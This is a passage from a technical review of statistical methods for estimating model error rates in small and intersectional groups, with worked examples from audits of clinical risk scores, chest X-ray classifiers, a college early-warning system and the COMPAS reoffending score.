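Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the audit's own groups. If a group's measured rate is Z, with sampling variance σ², the estimate is

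μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (Z − μ)

Here μ is the average rate across groups and τ² is the variance of their true rates. The auditor estimates τ² by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the observed variance of the group rates. Suppose μ is 20% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. A group with 12 cases has a standard error of about 11.5 points, so its own data get 16% of the weight, and a measured rate of 25% gives an estimate of 20.8%. With 1,200 cases, the group's data get 95% of the weight, and the same measured rate gives an estimate of 24.7%.

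### Modelling the scores

Counting missed cases discards much of what the scores contain. A sick patient just below the threshold and one far below it both count as one miss. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the full scores by fitting a second model, the "evaluation model", to the first model's output:

1. They choose a formula for the distribution of scores given a person's group, true outcome and other information, such as blood pressure. A simple version assumes a normal distribution whose mean adds separate contributions for sex, race, age and outcome. More complex versions add contributions for pairs of attributes.
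2. They fit the formula to everyone in the test data and draw thousands of plausible sets of parameters.
3. They check how well it predicts the scores of people left out of the fitting. The comparison is a smooth curve fitted to each group's scores alone. If that curve predicts better, they revise the formula or return to the raw estimate.
4. They simulate new scores for everyone and compute each group's metrics from the simulated scores.
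5. They repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples to get an interval. Refitting the slower models each time would take too long, so they reweight the original parameter draws to imitate each resample.

An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. If the normal distribution fitted to the scores of the group's sick members is centred one standard deviation above the threshold, the estimated FNR is 16%, even if the sample contains no missed cases.

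Miller and colleagues first tested this approach on five million simulated people with the demographic make-up of the US population. They created six artificial risk models and drew samples of up to 10,000 people. In every setting, at least one evaluation model estimated the AUROC, FPR and PPV more accurately than the raw method did. The gains were largest in the smallest groups, both in the simulations and in samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes.

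However, the wrong formula can make estimates less accurate. When the artificial scores depended on combinations of attributes, such as age and race together, a formula that only added each attribute's separate contribution gave much less accurate AUROC estimates than the raw method. The check in step 3 detected the problem.

The intervals were less successful than the estimates. This is how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value in the diabetes data:

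| Method | AUROC | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 95% | 58% | 53% |
| Evaluation model with demographics and outcome only | 22% | 18% | 54% |
| Evaluation model with clinical information and pairs of attributes | 89% | 52% | 71% |

Miller and colleagues say their intervals are as overconfident as the raw ones or only slightly more so. This is accurate for the last row but not for the demographics-only model.

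### Regression across intersectional groups

Later work by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, still pools people who share an attribute but models each group's error rate directly instead of the scores. The method therefore also works for systems that produce no risk score, such as speech recognition.

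Their main example is a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, divided by race, age and gender into 32 groups. It contains 620 women over 80, only six of them Hispanic. The regression predicts each group's rate from its race, age band and gender, from clinical averages such as the number of emergency visits, and from a separate term for each of the 32 groups. It minimises

Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)²/σ² + λ × Σ |coefficient|

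The first sum runs over the groups and gives more weight to those with less sampling error. The second penalises large coefficients. If λ is zero, the separate terms reproduce the raw rates, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same rate. Cross-validation gives a value in between. A small group's estimated rate can still differ from the rate predicted from its race, age and gender, but only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

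Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 test sets from 73,988 admissions and treated the full set as the truth. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James–Stein estimator (which shrinks every group by the same factor) were all substantially more accurate than the raw rates and Miller's method. The difference was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the raw ones, with coverage close to the stated level. Miller's intervals were narrower still, but their coverage was well below the stated level.

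The other two estimators had no standard method for intervals. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) gives one for an empirical Bayes estimator that combines raw rates with regression predictions. The combined estimates were more precise than either the raw rates or the regression predictions alone, and they agreed with the raw rates in large groups. Their intervals were consistently narrower than those for the raw rates, and coverage was close to the stated level.

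Regression can also test whether an intersectional group fares worse than its separate attributes would predict. Herlihy and colleagues applied this test to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found an extra combined effect of race and gender. After averaging each speaker's recordings, they found clear separate effects of race and gender but not enough evidence for the combined one. In the diabetes data, they detected no variation in FNR between groups, which they attributed to small samples rather than equal performance.

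### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that by default borrows nothing from other groups. It compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's, after sorting people into four cells by group membership and decision. If every cell has at least 30 people, the test uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Dirichlet-multinomial model, which extends the beta-binomial to more than two categories:

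1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four cells as a flat prior.
2. Draw many plausible sets of cell probabilities from the updated distribution.
3. Compute the gap in selection rates for each draw and take the middle 95%.

Either way, the test flags a group if the interval excludes zero. Restricting the data to people who have the outcome makes this a test of sensitivity.

A flat prior can strongly influence the estimate for a tiny group. In census income data, one group consisted of two girls under 18, neither of whom received the favourable prediction, compared with about 20% of everyone else. The normal approximation gave an absurdly narrow interval for the gap, from −20.4 to −19.2 points. The Dirichlet interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8. Its flat prior in effect added two imaginary members to the group, one of them favoured, which raised the estimated selection rate from 0% to 25%.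 The interval therefore lies mostly on the side of an advantage for the group and just excludes the gap in the data.

The choice of prior mattered less for larger groups. For 12 Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65, the flat prior gave an interval of −18 to 18 points, while a strong prior built from the training data gave −16 to 1. For 1,522 Black people, the choice of prior moved the limits by less than two points.

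Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using 20 random splits of the census and COMPAS data. The rule flagged small groups whose intervals included zero but did not flag a smaller, statistically significant gap in a large group. Nobody knows the true gaps in these data, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

Some groups are too small for the test to find a disadvantage. If 90% of people receive an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to detect a disadvantage, even if all of them are refused, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain, so a group whose interval includes zero contributes nothing. This avoids reacting to noise, but it gives no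 weight to real harm in groups too small for the test. *KAISEN* flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, which at least keeps them visible.

### Using records without outcomes

Hospitals often have many more patients with scores than with confirmed diagnoses. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example of how many diagnoses an audit might need. A minority group makes up 20% of the data, both groups have a base rate of 20%, and the true sensitivities are 95% and 90%. An auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled records to have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap in sensitivity to within one point.

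Their method corrects the scores using the few labelled records, then uses the corrected scores to estimate outcomes for everyone else. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the screening example had never been tested for the disease. If the corrected risks averaged 47% among the 170 flagged patients and 2.4% among the other 830, the auditor would expect about 80 detected and 20 missed cases, which gives an FNR of 20%.

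Each group gets its own correction curve, but the curves share a common prior, so a group with few labels relies partly on the others. Ji and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for gaps between women and men in the census income data:

| Gap and model | Labelled records | Labels only | With unlabelled records |
|---|---|---|---|
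| Accuracy, neural network | 10 | 19.7 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy, neural network | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity, neural network | 200 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, random forest | 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the unlabelled records made the estimate worse. More labels reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the bias caused by a correction curve of the wrong shape. For the same reason, the 95% intervals became less reliable with more labels. Their coverage was usually above 99% with 10 labels but as low as 92% with 100.

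The shared prior is a particular problem for FNR audits because it can lead them to undercount a minority's missed cases. If the minority's unflagged patients have a true risk of 10%, but a curve learned mainly from other patients estimates it at 2%, the audit will count only a fifth of the missed cases. Labelling a random sample of these unflagged patients would test for this directly.

### When group membership is inferred

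Sometimes people's group membership is unknown. US health records often lack reliable data on race and ethnicity, so analysts estimate both from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six groups. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study how using these estimates affects measured error rates.

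To estimate a group's FNR, the auditor adds up the membership probabilities of the missed patients and divides by the sum for all sick patients. Suppose there are 100 sick patients, 50 with a probability of 0.8 and 50 with a probability of 0.2. If the model missed 20 of the first 50 and 5 of the second, the weighted FNR is

(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) / (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50) = 17/50 = 34%

Now suppose the group really has 50 sick members and the model missed 20 of them, so the true FNR is 40%. The probabilities gave the right total, but they counted three too few members among the missed patients and three too many among the detected ones. Wastvedt and colleagues show that, in large samples, the bias is

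[(1 − W) × F × ε − W × (1 − F) × ε′] / q

W is the weighted FNR, F is the FNR for all patients, and q is the group's share of the sick. The average error in the membership probabilities is ε among missed patients and ε′ among detected ones. Here ε is −3/25 and ε′ is 3/75, so the bias is −6 percentage points.

An auditor who doesn't know the true groups can't calculate ε or ε′, but can try a range of values. If each error could be up to 0.03 in either direction, the true FNR would be between 31% and 37%. If each could be up to 0.12, the range would be 24% to 44%. Only the wider range contains the true 40%, so the auditor needs evidence about how large the errors could be.

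Wastvedt and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't require a choice of ε and ε′:

|bias| ≤ (1 + W) × |1 − estimated sick members / true sick members|

The true number can come from published disease rates. If the probabilities had implied 45 sick members instead of 50, with W still 34%, the bias could be at most 13 points. The bound assumes that the total error among missed patients is no larger than the total error among all sick patients. This holds whenever the probabilities err in the same direction for missed and detected patients. In the example above, the errors go in opposite directions and cancel out, so the bound is zero even though the estimate is 6 points too low.

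BISG is also least accurate for some of the smallest groups. Its AUROC for identifying members is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. In most simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, sampling error was still larger than the bias from inferring group membership.

They then audited an osteoporosis model on 100,000 records of women in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Some differences between groups' false positive rates remained if mistakes about race were unrelated to the model's mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake were perfectly correlated and the group proportions were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups' rates overlapped. The audit left out Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because there were no accurate figures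 for how common osteoporosis is among them.

### When shrinkage hides the harm

The main danger of borrowing is that it makes a badly served group look closer to average. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a metric for whether a model's explanations are equally stable across groups, shrinks each group's result toward the average before measuring disparity. The result for a group of n people gets a weight of n/(n + λ), the same formula as in the beta-binomial example. With λ set to 20, a group of 12 that is 40 points below the average would appear only 15 points below it.

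More generally, gaps between shrunken rates are biased downward, whereas gaps between raw rates are biased upward. In the empirical Bayes example, the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points. With 12 cases per group, the raw rates would have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points and the shrunken rates only 2. An auditor can reduce this problem by computing the gap within each draw from the Bayesian model, so that the estimated gap reflects the uncertainty in the rates. The usual formula for combining two groups' margins of error doesn't apply because, as Miller and colleagues note, pooled estimates for different groups are correlated.

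Shrinkage can also produce a narrow interval that misses the true rate. The table compares the coverage of 95% intervals from the Beta(2, 18) prior and from Wilson's formula in a group of 12 sick patients.

| True FNR | Average shrunken estimate | Coverage with the prior | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 25% | 16% | 84% | 91% |
| 40% | 21% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 25% | 7% | 96% |

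The prior works very well if the group is typical, but if the model misses half the group's sick patients, the interval excludes the group's true error rate in 93% of audits.

Defenders of pooling can reply that auditors should also publish the raw estimate. Herlihy and colleagues do this for speech recognition, where the regression moved the highest error rate, for Black men, toward the mean. Readers can then see the shrinkage, but they still don't know which estimate to believe, and an institution may quote the more favorable one.

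Varying the prior is more informative. Suppose the standard allows a maximum FNR of 20%. With 3 misses in 12 and a prior centred on 10%, the estimate is 20.6% if the prior is worth 5 observations, 15.6% if it is worth 20 and 11.6% if it is worth 100. The model fails the standard for this group in the first case and passes in the other two. Because the verdict depends on the prior, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive.

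Coverage needs checking group by group, because an average can hide poor coverage in one group. Herlihy and colleagues average coverage over all their groups. With 32 groups, the average would still be 95% if coverage were 96.5% in 31 of them and 48% in the other. Where no large dataset exists for a group, an auditor can simulate data with a known failure, such as an FNR of 50%, and count how often the method detects it.

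Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, since they are more accurate on average and less likely to lead auditors to investigate differences that are only noise. They are much less suitable for certifying that the model is safe for a small group, where the raw interval of 9% to 53% is better evidence than the shrunken 5% to 30% because it doesn't assume that the model performs similarly on this group and the others.

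## Audits of clinical models on patient records

Calculating an error rate assumes that the recorded outcome is correct, but in the best-known audit of a clinical model, the recorded outcome was the source of the bias.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, as measured by signs of uncontrolled illness. The score predicted health care costs, and because Black patients have less access to care, less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from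 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score was approximately calibrated for costs in both racial groups, according to *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong. Error rates can mislead in the same way, as an invented example shows. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 with serious health needs. Of those 200, 160 have high costs in group A, but only 80 do in group B, whose members have more trouble getting care. Nobody else has high costs, and the model flags 80% of the high-cost patients in each group and no one else.

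| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with serious needs | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, patients with high costs | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged | 128 | 64 |
| FNR measured against cost | 32 of 160 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| FNR measured against need | 72 of 200 = 36% | 136 of 200 = 68% |

As with the undiagnosed patients in the screening example, more data would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer, and the model would still miss two thirds of the people in group B who need help.

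Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit to name the proxies a system uses and explain why each one represents the underlying goal. The auditor can then test the score against another outcome closer to that goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with signs of illness. But records probably understate illness among people who seldom see a doctor, because a chronic condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it.

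### Local errors behind a good average

Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic patient records generated from the originals. Modenesi and colleagues used them to try out a method for finding where a model's predictions are too high or too low, and for whom:

1. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome from patients' features. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch.
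2. They group similar patients into "pockets" without using race, sex or the errors of the model under audit. A simpler grouping, based on linear regression, runs alongside.
3. On separate records, they average the prediction minus the outcome in each pocket, and compare that average between demographic groups.
4. They compute intervals that hold for all the pockets in a grouping at once, and list any pocket with too few people as untested.

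In simulations where only one demographic group's predictions were wrong, the method located the error better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. The false alarm rate was near or below 5% in most settings, but it reached 9% when the method looked for errors affecting everyone and the records were grouped into 150 clusters of unequal size, as hospital records might be.

The synthetic data cover 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients, so the 30% reserved for the audit contains about 1,600 patient-years from Black patients. Modenesi and colleagues converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number. Negative figures mean the score understated illness.

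| | Predicted minus recorded conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | −0.003 | −0.049 to 0.042 |
| Pocket with hypertension and many earlier conditions | −0.78 | −0.88 to −0.68 |
| Black minus White, all patients | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.47 |
| Black minus White, within the hypertension pocket | −0.61 | −0.92 to −0.31 |

The overall average looks almost perfect because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The score understated illness in the hypertension pocket, which holds a third of the patient-years, and overstated it by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions in the four healthier pockets.

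Part of the gap between Black and White patients arises because Black patients are more often in the hypertension pocket, where the score understates everyone's illness. This pocket contains 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White patient-years. That difference accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65 gap, on a rough calculation that treats the four healthier pockets as one. Most of the rest arises between Black and White patients in the same pocket, so correcting each pocket's average would not remove it. Changing the target narrowed the gap much more. A model trained to predict the number of conditions had no detectable racial gap within any pocket, and overall it understated Black patients' conditions by 0.13 more than White patients' (0.01 to 0.25).

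These figures describe the synthetic data. The synthesis did not keep each patient's records together, so the intervals leave out the sampling error from the original choice of patients.

Real hospital data allowed much less analysis by race. Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, a severity score that predicts death in intensive care, on 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals. It predicted 11.0% mortality, while observed mortality was 8.1%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points (0.9 to 4.8). In a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% and observed mortality was 2.4%. The data allowed comparisons of Black and White patients in only two pockets, and neither showed a detectable gap. Hispanic patients were concentrated in a few hospitals, so their records provided only about as much information as data from four hospitals, which was too little for any comparison with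 White patients.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays and on the three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They compared underdiagnosis rates, the share of images with disease that the model labels "no finding". They call this a false positive rate because they treat "no finding" as the positive result. If disease is the positive result, it is a false negative rate (FNR).

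Only the MIMIC collection, with 371,858 images, recorded race and insurance. There the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In the second collection and in the combined data, it also missed disease most often in women and younger patients. In the third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, it missed disease most often in men and patients over 80.

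Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain this reversal, because only 37 test images from patients over 80 carried the "no finding" label. By their definition, though, the underdiagnosis rate is calculated over the group's images that showed disease, and those 37 images are the denominator for the false-alarm rate instead.

The study's 95% intervals measure variation between training runs, not sampling error. The team trained five versions of each model from different random starting points, tested all five on the same patients, and based the interval on the spread of the results. If a group has 50 sick patients and the five versions miss 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 of them, an interval for the miss rate based on that spread runs from 38% to 42%. Wilson's interval for 20 missed patients out of 50 runs from 28% to 54%, because it accounts for how different the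 result could be with another 50 patients.

The gaps can also be interpreted in more than one way. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than random error. But differences in base rates could produce the same pattern. If young patients are less often ill, a model will tend to give them lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will then miss a larger share of their disease and raise fewer false alarms. In the study, a "no finding" result was more often correct for women and younger patients than for men and older ones, which fits this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, missed disease is no less harmful to a young patient. A separate threshold for each group might help, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that small intersectional groups have too little data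 to set one accurately.

Large age differences also appeared in a later type of model, which links images with text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model on the MIMIC data. The underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points, in groups of 29,209 and 25,350. Even if repeated images and healthy patients cut the usable sample to a tenth of its size, the margin of error for the gap would be only about 3 points.

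The evidence on sex is less consistent. Modenesi and colleagues audited two public classifiers that detect fluid around the lung and found no gap in calibration between women and men within any subset of images they could test. But they lacked the data to test subsets containing 53% of the women's images. Their result doesn't contradict the 2021 study, because they didn't measure missed cases.

### Suicide-risk models

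Suicide is so rare that even a very large dataset may contain few cases from a minority group. Coley and colleagues (2021) found that models predicting suicide after mental health visits worked well for White, Hispanic and Asian patients, but less well for Black patients and worse still for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a similar disparity for suicide attempts, with sensitivity sometimes at zero for Black patients. However, only one Black patient in the primary care test set had attempted suicide, and only twelve in the mental health test set. If a model misses the only case, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its sensitivity runs from 0% to 97.5%, which is almost uninformative. Missing all twelve would give an interval from 0% to 26%, which would be good evidence of a serious failure.

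The alternative is to collect data where the group is large. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* tested existing models on 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian. The sample included 324 patients who had attempted suicide, and about 300 cases are enough to estimate sensitivity to within 6 percentage points. The original validation data for one of the models listed no American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and in the data for another, these patients accounted for only 1.1% of visits.

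### A group of 42 students

Colleges, like hospitals, use risk models to direct scarce help to the people who seem to need it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies an early warning system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will not complete their programmes. Colleges usually can't change a vendor's model, so the researchers built a replica from the college's records and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions. Only 42 of the 42,138 students in their test set were in the "unknown gender" category, which combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing data.

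The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 completed their programmes and 24 did not. The table shows the model's errors before any adjustment, with the published bootstrap intervals for the small group.

| | Unknown gender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not complete, but not flagged | 7 of 24 = 29% (12% to 48%) | 56% | 41% |
| Completed, but flagged | 6 of 18 = 33% (12% to 57%) | 3% | 7% |

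The model wrongly flags successful students of unknown gender more often than successful women or men, since even the lower confidence limit for their rate, 12%, is above the rates for both. The size of the difference is unclear, because the interval runs from less than twice the rate for men to about eight times that rate. The model fails to flag struggling students of unknown gender less often than struggling women, but the data don't establish a difference from men. McConvey and colleagues consider failing to flag a struggling student the more insidious error, because an unflagged student never appears on an adviser's list.

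One adjustment relabels borderline students in the smallest group as likely to succeed. Among the 42 students in that group, it removed one wrong flag but also left three more struggling students unflagged, raising the number missed from 7 to 10 of 24. The intervals before and after overlap heavily (12% to 48% and 23% to 62%), but they describe the same 24 students. Because the method can only remove flags in this group, the share of struggling students who lose theirs is more useful. That share is 3 of 24, or 13%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 31%.

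Another adjustment flips predictions until the groups' error rates nearly match. It correctly left all 18 successful students of unknown gender unflagged. The published bootstrap interval for that rate runs from 100% to 100%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 81% to 100%. The method reached 100% by flagging far fewer students in every group, and the share of struggling students it left unflagged rose to 67% in the unknown-gender group, 84% among women and 73% among men.

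Two of the six adjustments also relied on group size, assuming that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students are fewer than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. When one method adjusted for residency status, all 706 of its changes were to international students' predictions, and the share of struggling international students who were not flagged rose from 56% to 77%.

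### A perfect AUROC from two patients

Two clinical papers from 2026 show that the conclusions a subgroup table can support depend heavily on the number of cases. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would not respond to the drug infliximab. Their table lists an AUROC of 1.000 for patients under 16, but only two of the 22 patients in that subgroup did not respond, and the model flagged neither. Its sensitivity in the subgroup was therefore zero, even though its accuracy was 91%.

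The AUROC was perfect because both non-responders ranked above all 20 responders, even though neither reached the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would rank a sample of this size perfectly about 16% of the time, so the result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.854 for patients aged 16 to 40. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the sensitivity runs from 0% to 84%. Jiang and colleagues give no intervals for subgroups, but they decline to draw conclusions about fairness and describe the results as a source of hypotheses.

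Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, had far more data, with 4,109 Black and 2,443 White patients. They report C-statistics, which for a yes-or-no outcome are the same as AUROCs:

| | Patients | Had a cardiovascular event | C-statistic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4,109 | 35.9% | 0.712 (0.696 to 0.728) |
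| White | 2,443 | 20.7% | 0.689 (0.662 to 0.716) |
| Everyone | 6,940 | 29.6% | 0.730 (0.717 to 0.743) |

The overall figure is higher than either group's, probably because it includes pairs of patients from groups with different event rates. Harris and colleagues point out that the two groups' intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap itself is more informative. The gap is 0.023, with an interval from about −0.008 to 0.054, so the data rule out a large difference in ranking but not a modest one.

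Harris and colleagues also report that observed and predicted events matched in every race and sex group they examined. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model uses Black race and sex as predictors. Ordinary logistic regression makes predicted and observed totals equal for any group with its own yes-or-no predictor in the data used to fit the model. Testing calibration by race requires new patients. They limit their conclusion of equitable performance to groups large enough to assess, which excludes the 38 Asian patients and the 83 patients of more than one race.

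### What the records leave out

Some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had classified as suicides or injuries of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of an "undetermined" classification were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people (2.22 to 2.57). Some people in the "undetermined" group probably died by suicide. An audit based on these records would count a false alarm if a model had flagged one of them, and a correct prediction if it had not.

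Other patients are lost to follow-up before their outcomes are known. Harris and colleagues excluded patients who had no recorded event and no visit after three years. This keeps everyone with a recorded event but only some of the people without one. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have an event, and 80% of the event-free patients return in group A but only 40% in group B. The observed event rates would be 24% and 38%, although the true rates are equal. A model fitted to these records would learn the false difference and appear well calibrated in both groups.

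X-ray collections contain only people who had an X-ray, so they omit disease in patients whose doctors never ordered one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that software produced their labels from clinical records, and that nobody had compared the software's accuracy across groups. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear correct.

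An audit of past records also can't measure how using a model would change care, and the care patients already received can distort the results. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, all of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents this in 40 patients in group A but only 10 in group B. The measured PPV would be 60% in group A and 90% in group B, so the model would look more accurate for the group with worse care. McConvey and colleagues faced a similar problem because the college had run support programmes but did not supply records of who received help. Harris and colleagues have not tested whether their risk calculator changes treatment or prevents heart attacks and strokes, and they call for prospective studies to find out.

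## Audits of court and hiring algorithms

Arrest records have a similar weakness to medical records, since a rearrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the defendant does. But many court and jail records are public, so ProPublica could audit the COMPAS reoffending score. Hiring records are rarely public and contain no outcomes for rejected applicants, so hiring audits mostly compare selection rates.

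### ProPublica's published counts

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind its 2016 investigation. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept only those scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag.

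The published counts for 7,214 defendants give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| FPR | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% | 32.3% |
| FNR | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% | 37.4% |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% | 61.4% |

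The accuracy gap between Black and White defendants is only 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.6). The false positive rate is 21.4 points higher for Black defendants (18.2 to 24.5 by Newcombe's method), and the false negative rate is 19.7 points higher for White defendants (16.0 to 23.5). COMPAS made too many false alarms about Black defendants and missed too many White reoffenders, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figures.

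ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate for both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White ones. Those figures are positive predictive values (PPVs), although the wording makes them easy to mistake for accuracies. Accuracy was lower for Black defendants than for White ones.

The size of the disparity also depends on the threshold and on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The difference was 11 percentage points, down from 21 with the lower threshold, but the ratio rose from about two to about three.

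COMPAS also has a score for violent reoffending, which was 70% accurate. That is higher than the accuracy of its general score, but a model that flagged nobody would have been 89% accurate, because only 11% of the people in the analysis were arrested for a violent offence. Four in five of the defendants flagged by the violence score had no such arrest. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

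### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the two groups had different base rates and that the PPV was the fairer comparison. ProPublica's own counts show that a flagged Black defendant was no less likely to reoffend than a flagged White one: the PPV was 3.8 points higher for Black defendants, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 7.7.

The base rates explain much of the FPR gap. If COMPAS's overall PPV of 61% and overall FNR of 37% had applied to both groups, Chouldechova's identity would still give an FPR of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

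Northpointe's defence is weaker for the defendants whom COMPAS did not flag. Rearrest rates were similar for Black and White defendants who were flagged, but among those rated low risk, 35.0% of Black defendants and 28.8% of White defendants were rearrested, a gap of 6.1 points (2.9 to 9.4). *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result after following defendants over time. In the low-risk group, the share rearrested was up to 6.5 points higher for Black defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in a permutation test.

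When the same study used return to custody instead of rearrest as the outcome, it found no racial difference in any risk group. Either outcome might be the better measure of reoffending. Rearrest includes people the police stopped for weak reasons, while return to custody depends on later decisions by prosecutors and judges. As with health costs and health needs, the choice of outcome can determine whether an audit finds a disparity.

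Reoffending rates among people rated high risk differed more by sex than by race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### The 1,064 defendants without a table

The published tables cover all defendants, Black defendants and White defendants. The other 1,064 people got no table of their own, but subtracting the two groups from the total gives their combined counts:

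| | The other 1,064 defendants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 713 of 1,064 = 67% | 64% to 70% |
| FPR | 128 of 680 = 19% | 16% to 22% |
| FNR | 223 of 384 = 58% | 53% to 63% |

COMPAS was as accurate for this group as for White defendants, but it missed a larger share of the group's reoffenders. The group's false negative rate was 10 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 16. The group also had fewer false alarms, so White defendants were not the group that COMPAS treated most leniently.

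In the public data file, this remainder consists of 637 Hispanic defendants, 377 listed as "Other", 32 Asian and 18 Native American, according to the toolkit Aequitas. The Hispanic group is large enough for a useful table. If 36% of its members reoffended, the same share as in the whole remainder, its FNR would have a denominator of about 230 people and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

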